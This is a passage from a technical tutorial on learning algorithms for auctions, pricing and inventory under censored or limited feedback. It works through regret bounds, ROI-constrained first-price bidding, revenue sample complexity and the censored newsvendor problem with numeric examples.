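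A broker with some money to spend can still use the safe shift. In the example, it could pay the seller 0.38 and charge the buyer 0.36. Every trade would go through, but the broker would lose 0.02 on each and have to earn it back in other rounds. In *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) study brokers who only have to break even over all rounds together, and prove regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the seller's and buyer's values are independent. For correlated or arbitrary values, the best rate is T^(3/4). With 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464 and T^(3/4) is 1,000.

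These rates compare the broker with the best single price. *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) compares the broker with the best random mixture of prices that breaks even on average. Against that benchmark, regret can again grow in proportion to T unless the densities are bounded, even if the broker learns whether each trader accepted. Without bounded densities, the profit and the gain from trade can both jump as the prices change, so a grid, however fine, can miss the one point that makes a good mixture possible.

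## Worked case: first-price bidding under a return target

An advertiser with a return target has to estimate how its rivals bid and stay within a limit that depends on that estimate, often while learning only whether it won. Deng and colleagues give one algorithm for full feedback and one for yes-or-no feedback. Both plan with an optimistic CDF, but only the full-feedback algorithm has an error bound that covers every bid.

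In each of T auctions, the bidder sees its value v for the item and then bids. The values are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the highest rival bids, which lie between 0 and 1, are independent draws from another, F. The bidder maximises the value it wins, subject to an ROI constraint.

Dividing every value by the required multiple reduces the constraint to total payment not exceeding total value. With a multiple of 2, the item worth 1 in the running example counts as 0.5. Overspending here means the expected total payment minus the expected total value in these units.

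### Why the best policy may mix two bids

Deng and colleagues start with an item worth 0.5 and a rival who bids 0 or 1 with equal probability. A bid of 0 wins half the auctions for free, for an average value of 0.25 per auction. A bid of 1 always wins but pays 1 for an item worth 0.5. The best single bid is therefore 0, which leaves the bidder with a surplus it cannot use. Bidding 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise wins an average value of 1/3 per auction and pays an average of 1/3.

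The same thing happens in the running example with a target multiple of 2. A bid of 0.2 wins half the auctions and has a surplus of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. A bid of 0.55 wins every auction and overspends by 0.05. Three bids of 0.55 therefore use up the surplus from one bid of 0.2, so the best policy bids 0.55 in 75% of auctions and wins 87.5% of them overall.

To handle such mixtures, Deng and colleagues plot each bid b as a point, with its average payment bF(b) on one axis and its chance of winning F(b) on the other. Mixing two bids gives any point on the straight line between them, so the best the bidder can do is the upper envelope of all these lines. They prove that this envelope is itself the curve of another distribution, F_conv, against which the bidder never needs to randomise. In the running example, for bids from 0.2 to 0.55,

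F_conv(b) = 3.5/(9 − 10b).

Against this imaginary rival, a single bid of 0.5 wins 87.5% of auctions and costs 0.4375 on average, the same as the best mixture. The algorithm chooses one bid against F_conv and then converts it into a random choice among at most two real bids.

### A price on overspending

Suppose for now that the bidder knows F. The algorithm keeps a number λ, the price of overspending, which starts at 1. In each auction it picks the bid that maximises

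(1 + λ) × vF_conv(b) − λ × bF_conv(b).

It then multiplies λ by exp(−g/√T), where g = (v − b)F_conv(b) is the auction's expected surplus. If the bid exceeds v, g is negative and λ rises, so payments count for more in the next auction. A positive g lowers λ.

In a first-price auction, an error in the estimate of F can change every bid, whereas in a second-price auction the bidder could bid v(1 + λ)/λ whatever the rivals do.

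In the running example, the bidder prefers 0.55 when λ is below 1.25 and 0.2 when it is above. With 10,000 auctions, each bid of 0.55 raises λ by about 0.05%, so λ takes about 446 auctions to rise from 1 to 1.25. By then the bidder has overspent by about 22. After that, λ stays near 1.25 and the bidder alternates between the two bids in the right three-to-one ratio.

The update multiplies λ by exp(−g/√T) after an auction with surplus g, so total overspending always equals √T × ln λ, and limiting λ limits overspending. The bidder never bids more than v(1 + λ)/λ, because a bid of 0 would score higher, so it overspends by at most 1/λ in one auction. If total overspending ever passed √T ln T, λ would exceed T, and all the remaining auctions together could add at most about 1. Deng and colleagues state the bound as 2√T ln T, or about 1,840 for 10,000 auctions. They also prove that regret is of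 order √T.

### Full feedback: raise the whole curve

When the bidder sees the highest rival bid after every auction, the algorithm works in stages of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on auctions. At the start of each stage, it computes the empirical CDF F̂ from all N rival bids seen so far. It adds

ε = ln N/√N

at every bid and caps the result at 1. It then runs the price method on this raised curve, F̄, for the whole stage, with λ starting again at 1. With 10,000 auctions there are 14 stages, and the last one begins after 8,191 observations.

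The DKW inequality guarantees that, with high probability, F̄ lies between F and F + 2ε at every bid. The proof uses this bound twice.

The first is to show that the best policy looks no worse under F̄ than it really is. A bid b costs b per win under either curve, but it wins more often under F̄. A bidder facing F̄ could therefore match the spend and wins that b gives under F by sometimes choosing to lose. Every policy available under F has a match under F̄, so the best value under F̄ is at least as high. The bound has to hold at every bid because nobody knows which bids the best policy uses.

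The second is to limit how much worse the planned bids do against the real rivals than forecast. Each bid wins less often than forecast, by at most 2ε, so the value won falls by at most 2ε per auction. Payments also fall, because the bidder pays only when it wins, so overspending rises by at most 2ε per auction. Here the bound matters only at the bids the algorithm submits, but those bids depend on the data.

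Together these give, for a stage of n auctions,

value won ≥ best value under F̄ − 2εn − order √n ≥ best value under F − 2εn − order √n.

The optimism is needed for the first step, not for exploration, since the bidder sees every rival bid. If the estimate were slightly low at cheap bids, the surplus that pays for expensive wins would shrink, and the forecast value of the best policy could fall by much more than ε.

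Each stage is one auction longer than all the earlier stages combined, so in a stage of n auctions, ε is about ln n/√n and the loss is about 2√n ln n. The square roots of the stage lengths add up to at most about 3.4 times the largest square root, so total regret and total overspending are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Exploring once and then committing would give the larger rate of T^(2/3).

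The allowance is much wider than necessary. After 8,191 observations, ε is about 0.100, while a DKW width with a failure probability of 1 in 8,191 is about 0.024. Over 10,000 auctions, the 2ε terms add up to about 3,300, a third of the maximum possible loss.

The actual overspending can be far below the bound. With an allowance of 0.1, the bidder in the running example estimates that a bid of 0.2 wins 60% of the time. It therefore bids 0.55 in 78% of auctions instead of 75% and overspends by 0.0065 per auction, while the bound allows 0.2. The bidder wins slightly more than the best permitted policy, so the only harm from optimism here is that the bidder misses the return target.

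The algorithm updates λ from the forecast surplus, not from what the bidder actually paid, so λ does not react to this overspending. The overspending continues until the next stage brings a better estimate. Updating from actual payments should correct it sooner, but Deng and colleagues' proof does not cover that version.

### Yes-or-no feedback: plan one step low, bid one step high

With yes-or-no feedback, a jump can hide between two tested bids, so the raised curve may be far from F at some bids. The second algorithm explores first and then commits:

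1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal steps. Bid each of 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to (K − 1)/K in M auctions, and record the win rates. A bid of 1 always wins, so it needs no test.
2. Replace each win rate with the highest rate at that bid or any lower one, so that the estimated curve never falls. Add an allowance ε, cap the result at 1, and carry each figure forward to the next tested bid.
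3. Shift the curve one grid step to the left, so that each bid gets the estimated chance of winning with the bid one step higher.
4. Run the price method on the shifted curve for all the remaining auctions.
5. Add one grid step to each planned bid before submitting it.

Deng and colleagues call the curve from step 3 "conservative", which is confusing because it is at least as high as the curve from step 2 at every bid, and therefore more optimistic. The conservative part is step 5, where the bidder pays one grid step more than planned.

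In this case, the profit-maximising bidder from the running example has K = 10 and enough trials to make sampling error negligible. After the shift, a bid of 0.5 appears to win every time, which gives the highest available forecast profit, 0.50. The bidder plans to bid 0.5 but submits 0.6, so it earns 0.40 instead of 0.25.

With the shift, the first use of the uniform bound works without any limit on the slope of F. For a bid b between the tested bids c and c + 1/K, the shifted curve uses the raised estimate at c + 1/K, which is at least F(c + 1/K) and therefore at least F(b). The curve can greatly overestimate F at some bids but never underestimates it, so the best policy still looks no worse than it is.

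The second use still works because the algorithm submits only tested bids. The shifted curve is flat between grid points, so the lowest bid that gives any chosen chance of winning is on the grid, and adding one step gives another grid bid. At that bid, the estimated chance of winning is within 2ε of the true one. It also equals the estimate used in the plan, so the plan's forecast value still holds, and the only added cost is 1/K for each win.

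That extra cost affects only the return target. With a target multiple of 2 and K = 10, the bidder plans to bid 0.5 every time, which would just meet the target. It submits 0.6 instead, wins every auction and overspends by 0.1 in each, for a multiple of 1.67. On the same grid, a bidder who planned with the true prices of the tested bids would mix 0.2 and 0.6, meet the target and win 80% of auctions, compared with the best possible 87.5%.

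### Where T^(3/4) comes from

The algorithm loses value in three main ways. Exploration takes KM auctions and can lose up to 1 in each. Errors of about 1/√M in the estimated win rates lose about T/√M over the remaining auctions. Bidding one step higher loses up to T/K. Increasing K raises the first loss and lowers the third, while increasing M raises the first and lowers the second. Setting all three equal gives M = K² and K⁴ = T, so K = T^(1/4), M = √T, and each loss is T^(3/4).

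With 100 million auctions, K is 100 and M is 10,000. Exploration takes a million auctions, or 1% of the total.

| Source | Formula | Ignoring constants and logarithms | With a 95% union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | KM | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error in the win rates | T/√M, or 2εT | 1,000,000 | 4,100,000 |
| Bidding one step higher | T/K | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column uses an ε of about 0.020. Adding 2√T ln T for the price method brings the bound on overspending to about 6.4 million.

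The running example does much better than this. During exploration, the bidder wins 625,000 of the million auctions, while the best policy would win 875,000, and it overspends by about 99,000. In the other 99 million auctions, if we ignore sampling error, it plans to mix bids of 0.19 and 0.54 but submits 0.20 and 0.55. It wins about 90% of these auctions and overspends by 0.009 in each, or about 890,000 in all. Its multiple is 1.96 instead of 2.

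Of the three costs, only exploration and sampling error appear in the regret bound, while T/K appears only in the bound on overspending. A bidder who considered only regret would therefore choose a coarse grid. With K = 10 and about 46,000 trials of each bid, exploration and sampling error would each cost about 460,000, less than half as much as before, but overspending from the grid could reach 10 million.

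### Meeting the target exactly

An advertiser may want a guarantee that it never misses the target. In *No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints*, Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao (2024) provide one by combining two algorithms. The first wins as much value as it can but may overspend slightly. The second tries only to maximise surplus and never makes a bid that could lose money on an item. The bidder uses the first whenever its accumulated surplus is at least 1, which is enough to cover the largest possible loss in a single auction, and the second otherwise.

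If the first algorithm overspends by V and the second earns an average surplus of β per auction, the second needs about V/β auctions to earn back the overspending. The extra regret is about twice that number.

In the running example, the safe bid of 0.2 has a surplus of 0.15. Bidding it in an extra 5.6% of auctions would cancel the overspending of 0.009 in the others. The combined policy then bids 0.55 in exactly 75% of auctions, which is the best policy, so the repair loses no value here. In general it does lose some, because the best policy may not use the bids with the most surplus. Aggarwal and colleagues also require bounds that hold with high probability. Deng and colleagues bound the expected overspending, so their algorithm would need a stronger analysis before the repair applied.

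Some cost is unavoidable when surplus is scarce. In an example by Aggarwal and colleagues, a bidder in second-price auctions occasionally gets an item worth 1 for nothing, with probability β. Otherwise it can pay 1 for an item worth slightly less. Winning everything breaks even on average, but the accumulated surplus moves up and down at random, and a bidder who must never be in deficit has to skip items whenever it runs out. They prove that the expected regret is at least

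(1 − 2β)√(T/(2πβ(1 − β))).

Over 10,000 auctions this is about 106 if β is 0.1 and about 390 if β is 0.01.

### How much better a bidder could do

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that yes-or-no feedback can force regret of order T^(2/3) in first-price auctions. Their bidder always values the item at 1, has a budget of 1/4 per auction and wants to win as often as possible.

This looks like an easy problem, since the bidder could search for the single bid that uses up the budget on average. But mixing two bids can win up to twice as many auctions as the best single bid, and the proof relies on such mixtures. The rival's distribution is built around

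F(b) = 3/(4 − b),

which makes the chance of winning equal to 3/4 plus a quarter of the average payment. All the bids then lie on one straight line, so almost any pair of them, mixed to use up the budget, wins 13/16 of auctions.

As in the lower bound for posted prices, an adversary makes one option slightly better than the rest, here by raising the chance of winning at one of about T^(1/3) possible bids. The increase is about T^(−1/3), so the bidder needs about T^(2/3) tries at a bid to detect it, and testing every candidate would use up all T auctions. A bidder who misses the special bid loses about T^(−1/3) in each auction, or T^(2/3) in total. The constant in the proof is only about 0.01, so with 100 million auctions the guaranteed loss is about 2,000, far below the million or more in Deng and colleagues' upper bound.

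Deng and colleagues cite this result as showing that √T is impossible in their setting too. But the proof covers a bidder with a budget and no return target, so a bidder with only a return target would need a separate argument, though a similar construction may well work.

Aggarwal and colleagues also have an algorithm with regret of order T^(3/4) under yes-or-no feedback, but they compare it with a weaker benchmark, the best rule whose bid changes gradually with the bidder's value. If values vary in the running example, the best rule bids 0.2 for low values and jumps to 0.55 above some threshold. A gradual rule must use the bids in between for some values, and those bids cost more than 0.2 and win no more often. Deng and colleagues reach the same rate against the best rule of any kind, but they assume that the bidder's value is independent of the rival bids. Aggarwal and colleagues allow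 the two to be related when the bidder has full feedback, though the general version of their algorithm for that case takes exponential time.

*Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves regret of order T^(2/3) with yes-or-no feedback and a return target. It assumes that the highest rival bid is a weighted sum of known auction features plus noise whose CDF has a limited slope, and that some policy beats the target by a fixed margin. The slope condition excludes the running example, because the rival's bids there have atoms.

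The paper's abstract gives the same T^(2/3) rate for regret and for missing the return target, but its detailed result for the target is weaker. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Yes-or-no feedback | Regret | Overspending | At T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | 215,000 and 4,600,000 |

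The newer algorithm has a better bound on regret and a worse one on the target. It also solves a harder problem, because the bidder does not know its own value, which is the effect of showing the advertisement compared with what the customer would have done anyway. The bidder sees what happens with the advertisement when it wins and without it when it loses, but never both for the same customer. To learn the difference, the algorithm sometimes tosses a coin to choose between bidding 0, which never wins under the paper's assumptions, and bidding 1, which always does. These experiments account for the T^(5/6) term.

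Hu and colleagues tested the method on auction features from iPinYou, a real bidding platform, with simulated values and rival bids. With full feedback and a budget, the method had the lowest regret in all four campaigns over 30,000 auctions and spent about 99% of the budget. A simpler price-based method that plugged in estimated values spent 33% to 39%. With a return target, Hu and colleagues' method again had the lowest regret, but a more cautious method missed the target by less.

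Without such assumptions, not knowing one's value can be much more damaging. *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (2023) proves that regret can then be at least T/13 with yes-or-no feedback, where the bidder sees an item's value only after winning it. In the hard case, the item is either worth 1, with a rival bid just below some number b*, or worth 0, with a rival bid just above it. Only a bid very close to b* wins the good items and avoids the worthless ones. An algorithm can try only finitely many bids, so for some b* none of them is close enough. Raising the bid by a small step protects a bidder who knows its value, but here it wins worthless items. Hu and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the value and the rival bid are independent given the auction's features.

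### When a losing bidder sees the winning bid

Many auctions announce the winning bid, so a bidder sees the highest rival bid only after losing. *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) calls this one-sided feedback, which is much closer to full feedback than to yes-or-no feedback.

This is because the bidder learns from each auction whether any higher bid would have won. If it loses, it sees the rival bid and can check any other bid against it. If it wins, any higher bid would have won too. In the running example, a bidder who bids 0.2 sees the rival bid of 0.55 the first time it loses, and so finds the second jump. A bidder who always bids 0.55 never loses and learns nothing about how often 0.2 would have won.

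A bidder can therefore keep a list of bids that might still be best, always submit the lowest one, and drop a bid once the data show that another is better. It then learns as much about the remaining bids as it would with full feedback. In the running example, a profit-maximising bidder who starts at 0.2 needs about 1,150 auctions to rule that bid out with a DKW band at 95% confidence. It loses 0.05 per auction, about 58 in total, and bids 0.55 from then on.

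Han and colleagues reach regret of order √T under this feedback, up to logarithmic factors, even though the bidder's value changes from auction to auction. A budget makes learning harder because it changes which bids are worth trying. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* that a 2022 algorithm by Ai and others had regret of order T^(7/12) with a budget, and that *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* reduced this to √T under extra conditions on the bidder's values.

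Fu and colleagues extend the √T rate to rival bids that depend on the auction's features. They assume that the highest rival bid equals an unknown multiple of one feature plus noise. Fitting this model to the observed bids alone would bias the estimate, because the bidder sees only the rival bids that beat its own.

Their solution uses only the top of the distribution. They subtract a candidate multiple of the feature from each rival bid and find the 99th percentile of what remains, once for auctions where the feature is low and once for those where it is high. At the correct multiple, the two percentiles match. The unseen rival bids were all below the bidder's value, so as long as the 99th percentile lies above that level, treating those bids as extremely low doesn't change the percentile.

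This works only if, for every value of the feature, there is at least a 1% chance that the rival's bid exceeds the item's value to the bidder by a fixed margin. The condition fails for an advertiser who values the item far more than anyone else, and for the bidder in the running example, whose rival never bids above 0.55. These one-sided results also concern profit, with or without a budget, and do not cover a return target.

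The benefit depends on the seller reporting honestly. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) studies a seller who may tell a losing bidder the higher of the real rival bid and an invented one. Suppose the rival in the running example bids 0.55 and the seller reports 0.8. A bidder who believes the report would bid 0.8 to be sure of winning and pay 0.25 too much. The seller cannot change who wins, so the bidder still gets reliable win-or-loss feedback. The paper's method uses the reports when they are informative and otherwise relies on wins and losses, as in posted pricing.

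## Recognise when the data cannot give a useful bound

A bidder who cannot measure the win rate between two tested bids can still stay safe by bidding one step higher. There is no similar fix when a seller may never see the rare customer who would pay a very high price, or when a shop keeps selling out and cannot see how much more it could have sold. In these two cases, collecting more records of the same kind may not help.

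### A tiny error in the CDF can hide all the revenue

Suppose a buyer's value is z² with probability 1/z and 0 otherwise. With z = 1,000, one customer in 1,000 would pay 1,000,000, so a price of 1,000,000 earns 1,000 per customer on average. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) uses this family to show that no fixed number of samples is enough to set a near-optimal price for every distribution.

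A sample of 100 customers misses the large value about 90% of the time. The empirical CDF then puts every customer at 0, so the estimated revenue is zero at every price. Yet the CDF's largest error is only 0.001, well inside the DKW width of 0.136. The earlier bound of Mε on the payoff error is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, which equals all the available revenue. A small sup-norm error therefore limits the payoff error only when the payoff has an upper limit.

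Biasing the estimate up or down does not help either. A conservative estimate stays at 0, and an optimistic one requires a known maximum, which the seller lacks. Guessing z too low or too high loses revenue. A seller who guesses that z is 100 charges 10,000 and earns 10 per customer, 1% of what is possible. One who guesses 1,001 charges slightly more than 1,000,000 and sells nothing.

With 3,000 samples, the seller would see the large value about 95% of the time. But if z were 1,000,000, the seller would miss it 99.7% of the time with the same number of samples, and the seller cannot tell in advance which case applies.

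The bidder in the running example does not have this problem. If one rival in 1,000 bids 1,000,000, the bidder loses that auction, which reduces its average profit by at most 0.001 per auction when the item is worth 1.

### Assume something about the largest values

*Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) gives the number of samples a seller needs to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best revenue from a single buyer. If all values lie between 1 and a known limit H, the number is about H/ε². It grows with H because a few customers with high values can determine the best price. A price of 1 sells to everyone and earns 1 per customer, but a price of H earns an average of 2 per customer if two in every H would pay it. The seller needs a sample of about H customers to notice them.

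Regular distributions need not have an upper limit, but they rule out the example above. A regular distribution's revenue is a concave function of the chance of a sale, so its curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Suppose a price that one customer in 1,000 accepts earns 1,000 per customer on average. The price that half of customers accept must then earn at least about 500, so half of customers value the item at 1,000 or more, which any reasonable sample would show.

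The assumption is so strong that even one observation is useful. *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) recounts that a seller who charges the single value it has seen earns at least half of the best revenue on average. The next customer's chance of accepting that price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the average revenue is the area under the curve of revenue against that chance. Because the curve is concave, this area is at least that of the triangle below its peak, which is half the best revenue.

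Monotone hazard rate distributions have thinner tails. Their best price always sells to at least 37% of customers (1/e), so a sample is unlikely to miss the buyers who would pay it. Huang and colleagues prove that about 1/ε^1.5 samples are enough to choose a near-optimal price, fewer than the 1/ε² needed to measure the revenue of one fixed price to the same accuracy. Revenue estimates for nearby prices tend to be too high or too low together, so the seller can rank the prices correctly without estimating the revenue of any one accurately.

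### Ignore the top few samples

Regularity alone does not make the plain estimate safe. Suppose a price p of 2 or more sells with probability 0.5/(p − 1), and a lower price sells with probability 2/(p + 2). The resulting distribution of customer values is regular. The best price is 2, which earns 1 per customer on average, while very high prices earn about 0.5.

With 1,000 samples, the largest value exceeds 1,001 about 39% of the time. When it does, the plain estimate of the chance of selling at a price equal to that value is 1 in 1,000, so the forecast revenue is above 1. The seller is then likely to choose that price and lose half the revenue. Increasing the sample to a million does not reduce this 39% chance, because the largest value grows with the sample.

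The guarded rule in *Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample* (Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan, 2014) solves this by excluding the highest values as prices. It sorts the m samples from highest to lowest and considers only the values from position εm onwards. The excluded samples still count as customers who would buy at lower prices. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.05, 50 customers in the sample would accept the highest price the rule considers. In the example that price is about 11, with a forecast of about 0.55, so the rule chooses a price near 2.

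The guard loses little revenue when the distribution is regular. Revenue is then concave in the share of customers who buy, so even if almost nobody accepts the best price, the price accepted by a share ε of customers earns at least 1 − ε times as much. The rule needs about 1/ε³ samples, because measuring the sales rate to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/ε² buyers, and only a share ε of customers buy at the highest price considered.

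Without regularity, the guard gives only a weaker guarantee. Huang and colleagues compare the seller's revenue only with the revenue from prices that at least a share δ of customers accept. In the example with z = 1,000 and δ = 1%, all such prices earn nothing, so the guarantee is worthless. The guard stops the seller from setting prices based on outliers, but it cannot detect a rare customer whose high value would justify a high price.

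The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that no method needs fewer samples by more than such factors.

| Assumption | Samples needed | With ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Values between 1 and H | H/ε² | 400,000 if H = 1,000 |
| Regular | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Monotone hazard rate | 1/ε^1.5 | About 90 |
| None, but compares only with prices that a share δ accept | 1/(δε²) | 40,000 if δ = 1% |

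Auctions with several bidders need similar protection. Cole and Roughgarden remove the highest samples before computing the auction. For n bidders with regular distributions, Guo and colleagues' proof caps the top ε/(2n) share of each bidder's values, which loses at most a share ε of the best revenue. With ten bidders and ε = 5%, the cap applies to the top 0.25%. *Beyond Regularity* (2024) extends the sample bounds for a minimum price shared by all bidders to two wider families of distributions, quasi-regular and quasi-MHR.

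The seller cannot tell from the sample alone which row of the table applies. If none of m customers has a value above some level, up to about 3/m of all customers could still be above it, at 95% confidence. If the seller knows from other sources that nobody would pay more than B, those customers could add at most 3B/m to the revenue per customer. With 1,000 samples, this is 0.3 if B is 100 and 3,000 if B is 1,000,000. The seller can calculate this before collecting any data. If the result is large compared with the expected revenue, the seller needs either a smaller B or an assumption about the tail of the value distribution.

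### Sales records stop at the largest stock

In the newsvendor problem, each unit of unmet demand costs b and each unsold unit costs h. An extra unit of stock saves b if it sells and costs h otherwise. The best order is therefore the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least b/(b + h), called the critical ratio.

A shop that has never held more than λ units can learn, with enough records, the CDF of demand below λ and the share of days when demand was λ or more, but nothing about how demand is spread above λ.

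*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) gives a short proof that sales records can make a good order impossible to find. Suppose the shop has always held 10 units and sold them all, demand could be as high as 30, and the unit shortage cost b and holding cost h are both 0.5. The records would be the same whether demand was always 10 or always 30. An order of y units, with y between 10 and 30, costs 0.5(y − 10) more than the best order if demand is 10, and 0.5(30 − y) more if demand is 30. These two excess costs add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, however long the records are.

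*The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) shows exactly when the problem arises. Let g be the share of days on which demand is below λ. If g is at least b/(b + h), the best order is below λ and the shop can learn it from its records, even if it sometimes sold out. If g is smaller, no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks to zero, unless λ is the highest order that could be best.

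A food stall buys meals for 2, sells them for 10 and throws away the rest. A missed sale costs 8 and a leftover meal costs 2, so the critical ratio is 0.8. The stall has never stocked more than 100 meals, and demand was below 100 on 60% of days. Since 0.6 is less than 0.8, the records do not show the best order. If each meal cost 5, the ratio would be 0.5 and the same records would be enough.

### The order that limits the worst loss

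When the best order is out of reach, the stall can choose the order with the smallest worst-case loss. This requires a number M that the best order cannot exceed. Hssaine and Sinclair's formula for the order is equivalent to

λ + w(M − λ), where w = (b/(b + h) − g)/(1 − g),

and the loss that no method can avoid in the worst case is h × w(M − λ).

If M is 200 for the stall, w is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5, so the stall should order 150. In the worst cases, the unseen demand is always exactly 100 or always exactly 200.

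| Order | Daily loss if the unseen demand is 100 | Daily loss if it is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on M. If M is 500, the order rises to 300 and the unavoidable loss to 400. If M can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss, which is the same problem that rare large values cause. M only has to be an upper limit on the best order, so the stall could set it to the number of people who walk past each day.

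The stall can test which case applies before ordering. Hssaine and Sinclair's test uses only the N days on which the shop held its largest stock. It computes the share of those days that ended with stock left over and compares it with the critical ratio, using the DKW width for N observations as the error allowance.

1. If the share is above the ratio by at least the allowance, order the matching quantile of sales on those days.
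2. If it is below the ratio by more than the allowance, use the formula above with the observed share in place of g.
3. Otherwise, order λ.

With 200 days at 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.096, so a share of 0.60 is clearly too low for a ratio of 0.8. If the share were 0.85, the stall would need about 738 days to be confident that its records were sufficient.

The rule's loss approaches the unavoidable loss at the rate 1/√N, but the bound is loose. For the stall with 200 days, the bound allows an extra loss of 384 per day, although no order between 100 and 200 can lose more than 200.

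Hssaine and Sinclair's simulations show how much the cap on demand matters. In one, demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a missed sale costs 9, a leftover unit costs 1 and the best order is 89. With a largest past stock of about 70, their rule's worst-case loss was 4.5% above the unavoidable level, while treating sales as demand gave a loss three times the unavoidable level. But they set the cap, M, to 320, so their rule orders about 237 units. On the demand they simulated, that order loses about 140 per period, while ordering 70 loses about 19. The worst-case order is a good choice only for someone who takes the worst case seriously, and it would lose much less with a tighter cap.

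### Use the sold-out days when the records are sufficient

Treating sales as demand gives the wrong answer even when the best order is below λ. In Hssaine and Sinclair's simulation with a largest stock of about 95, this method's cost was 11% above the best possible, and the cost of a method that discards the sold-out days was 8% above. Methods that account for the missing demand came within about 0.3% of the best possible cost.

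The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, developed for survival data. It gives every day equal weight, then passes the weight of each sold-out day to the days with higher sales. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* gives an example with sales of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, as shares of the highest possible demand, where the shop sold out on the days with 0.3 and 0.7. The estimator gives 20% of the weight to 0.1, 27% to 0.5 and 53% to 0.9. With a critical ratio of one half, the shop should order 0.9, while treating sales as demand would suggest 0.5.

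This correction assumes that the shop's stock on each past day was unrelated to that day's demand. Managers often stock more when they expect a busy day, and the records may not include their forecasts. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, show that the records may then not be enough to determine even how common the observed values are.

In the paper's example, a shop's daily demand is 0 or 1. On 20% of days the shop had stock and demand was 0, on 20% it had stock and demand was 1, and on 60% it had no stock. If demand on the days without stock followed the same pattern as on the others, it would be 0 half the time. If the odds of no demand on those days could differ from the odds on days with stock by a factor of up to 11, the overall chance of no demand could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

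Suppose placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover unit costs 0.20 and a missed sale costs 0.80. The shop should order if the chance of no demand is 25%, but not if it is 75%. The wrong choice costs an extra 0.25 in either case, and more records from the same manager would not reduce this loss. The factor of 11 also has to come from outside the records, and if it is too small, the true distribution may lie outside the range. Chen, Jin and Qin also show that if leftover stock carries over, the records may not be enough to identify the best policy for several periods together, even when they are enough to identify the best order for each period on its own.

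### Past reserve prices hide low bids

Auction records lack low valuations, because bidders who value the item below the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, do not bid. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) gives two distributions of bidders' valuations that produce identical records when the past reserve was 1, although their best reserves are 2/3 and 1/2.

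If the hazard rate is monotone, we can sometimes tell whether the best reserve is among the prices with visible bids. The hazard rate is the relative rate at which demand falls as the price rises. Suppose the lowest past reserve is 100 and demand just above it falls by 0.5% for each increase of 1 in the price. Revenue per bidder is then rising at 100, so the best reserve is among the prices with visible bids. If demand falls by 2% instead, revenue is falling at 100 and the best reserve is at or below 100.

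In the second situation, the seller can still find the best reserve if the share of missing bidders is as high as the assumption allows. If the hazard rate is at most 2% below 100, at most 86% of bidders can have values under 100. If the share is that high, the rate must be 2% everywhere below 100, and the best reserve is 1/0.02 = 50. If the share is smaller, the reserve that minimises the worst-case loss is strictly between 50 and 100. Marla and colleagues prove that keeping the old reserve is always worse in such cases. In eBay auctions for Palm Pilot handheld computers, reusing the opening bid lost up to 54% of the best revenue.

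### Collect different data

A decision-maker can check for these problems before collecting any data by looking for two distributions that would produce the same records but have different best actions. *A Tale of Two Cities* (2024) does this for prices that a shop has never tried. Suppose 50% of customers buy at 10 and 30% buy at 20. If demand never rises with the price, between 30% and 50% would buy at 15. Revenue per customer would then be between 4.5 and 7.5 at 15, compared with 5 at 10 and 6 at 20. As with a jump between two tested bids, the shop can find out whether 15 is the better price only by trying it.

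A few such trials can be far more useful than a long record. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* calculates the worst-case loss of the Kaplan–Meier method exactly, for a critical ratio of 0.8. With sold-out records alone, the loss stops falling after a few tens of observations. Replacing one of 50 ordinary days with a day at maximum stock cuts the loss by about 23.5%, and replacing five cuts it by about 61%.

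In another of its calculations, a shop that stocked 70% of the maximum for 95 days and the maximum for five days has about the same worst-case loss as one that stocked 90% for 100 days. These gains depend on recording which days sold out. If the shop treats sales as demand, adding ordinary days can raise the worst-case loss, because they outweigh the few accurate ones.

For the food stall, a trial day with 200 meals loses at most 200 compared with the best order, while ordering 150 can lose 100 every day. Twenty trial days therefore lose no more than 40 worst-case days at 150. The stall can stop below 200 if it reaches a stock level that leaves meals unsold on clearly more than 80% of days, because the best order must then be below that level. Ordering 150 also helps, because the stall then sees demand between 100 and 150, which the old records could not show. The stall should pick the trial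 days at random, because trials held only on days it expects to be busy would bring back the problem of the unrecorded forecast.

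## Check that a stated bound is true

Every guarantee so far depends on the band containing the true curve. When it does not, the formulas still produce a choice, with nothing to show that the choice is wrong. A band that failed to contain the true curve may be why the cautious bidding algorithm GCB_safe missed its return target more often than its theorem allows.

### How a computed band goes wrong

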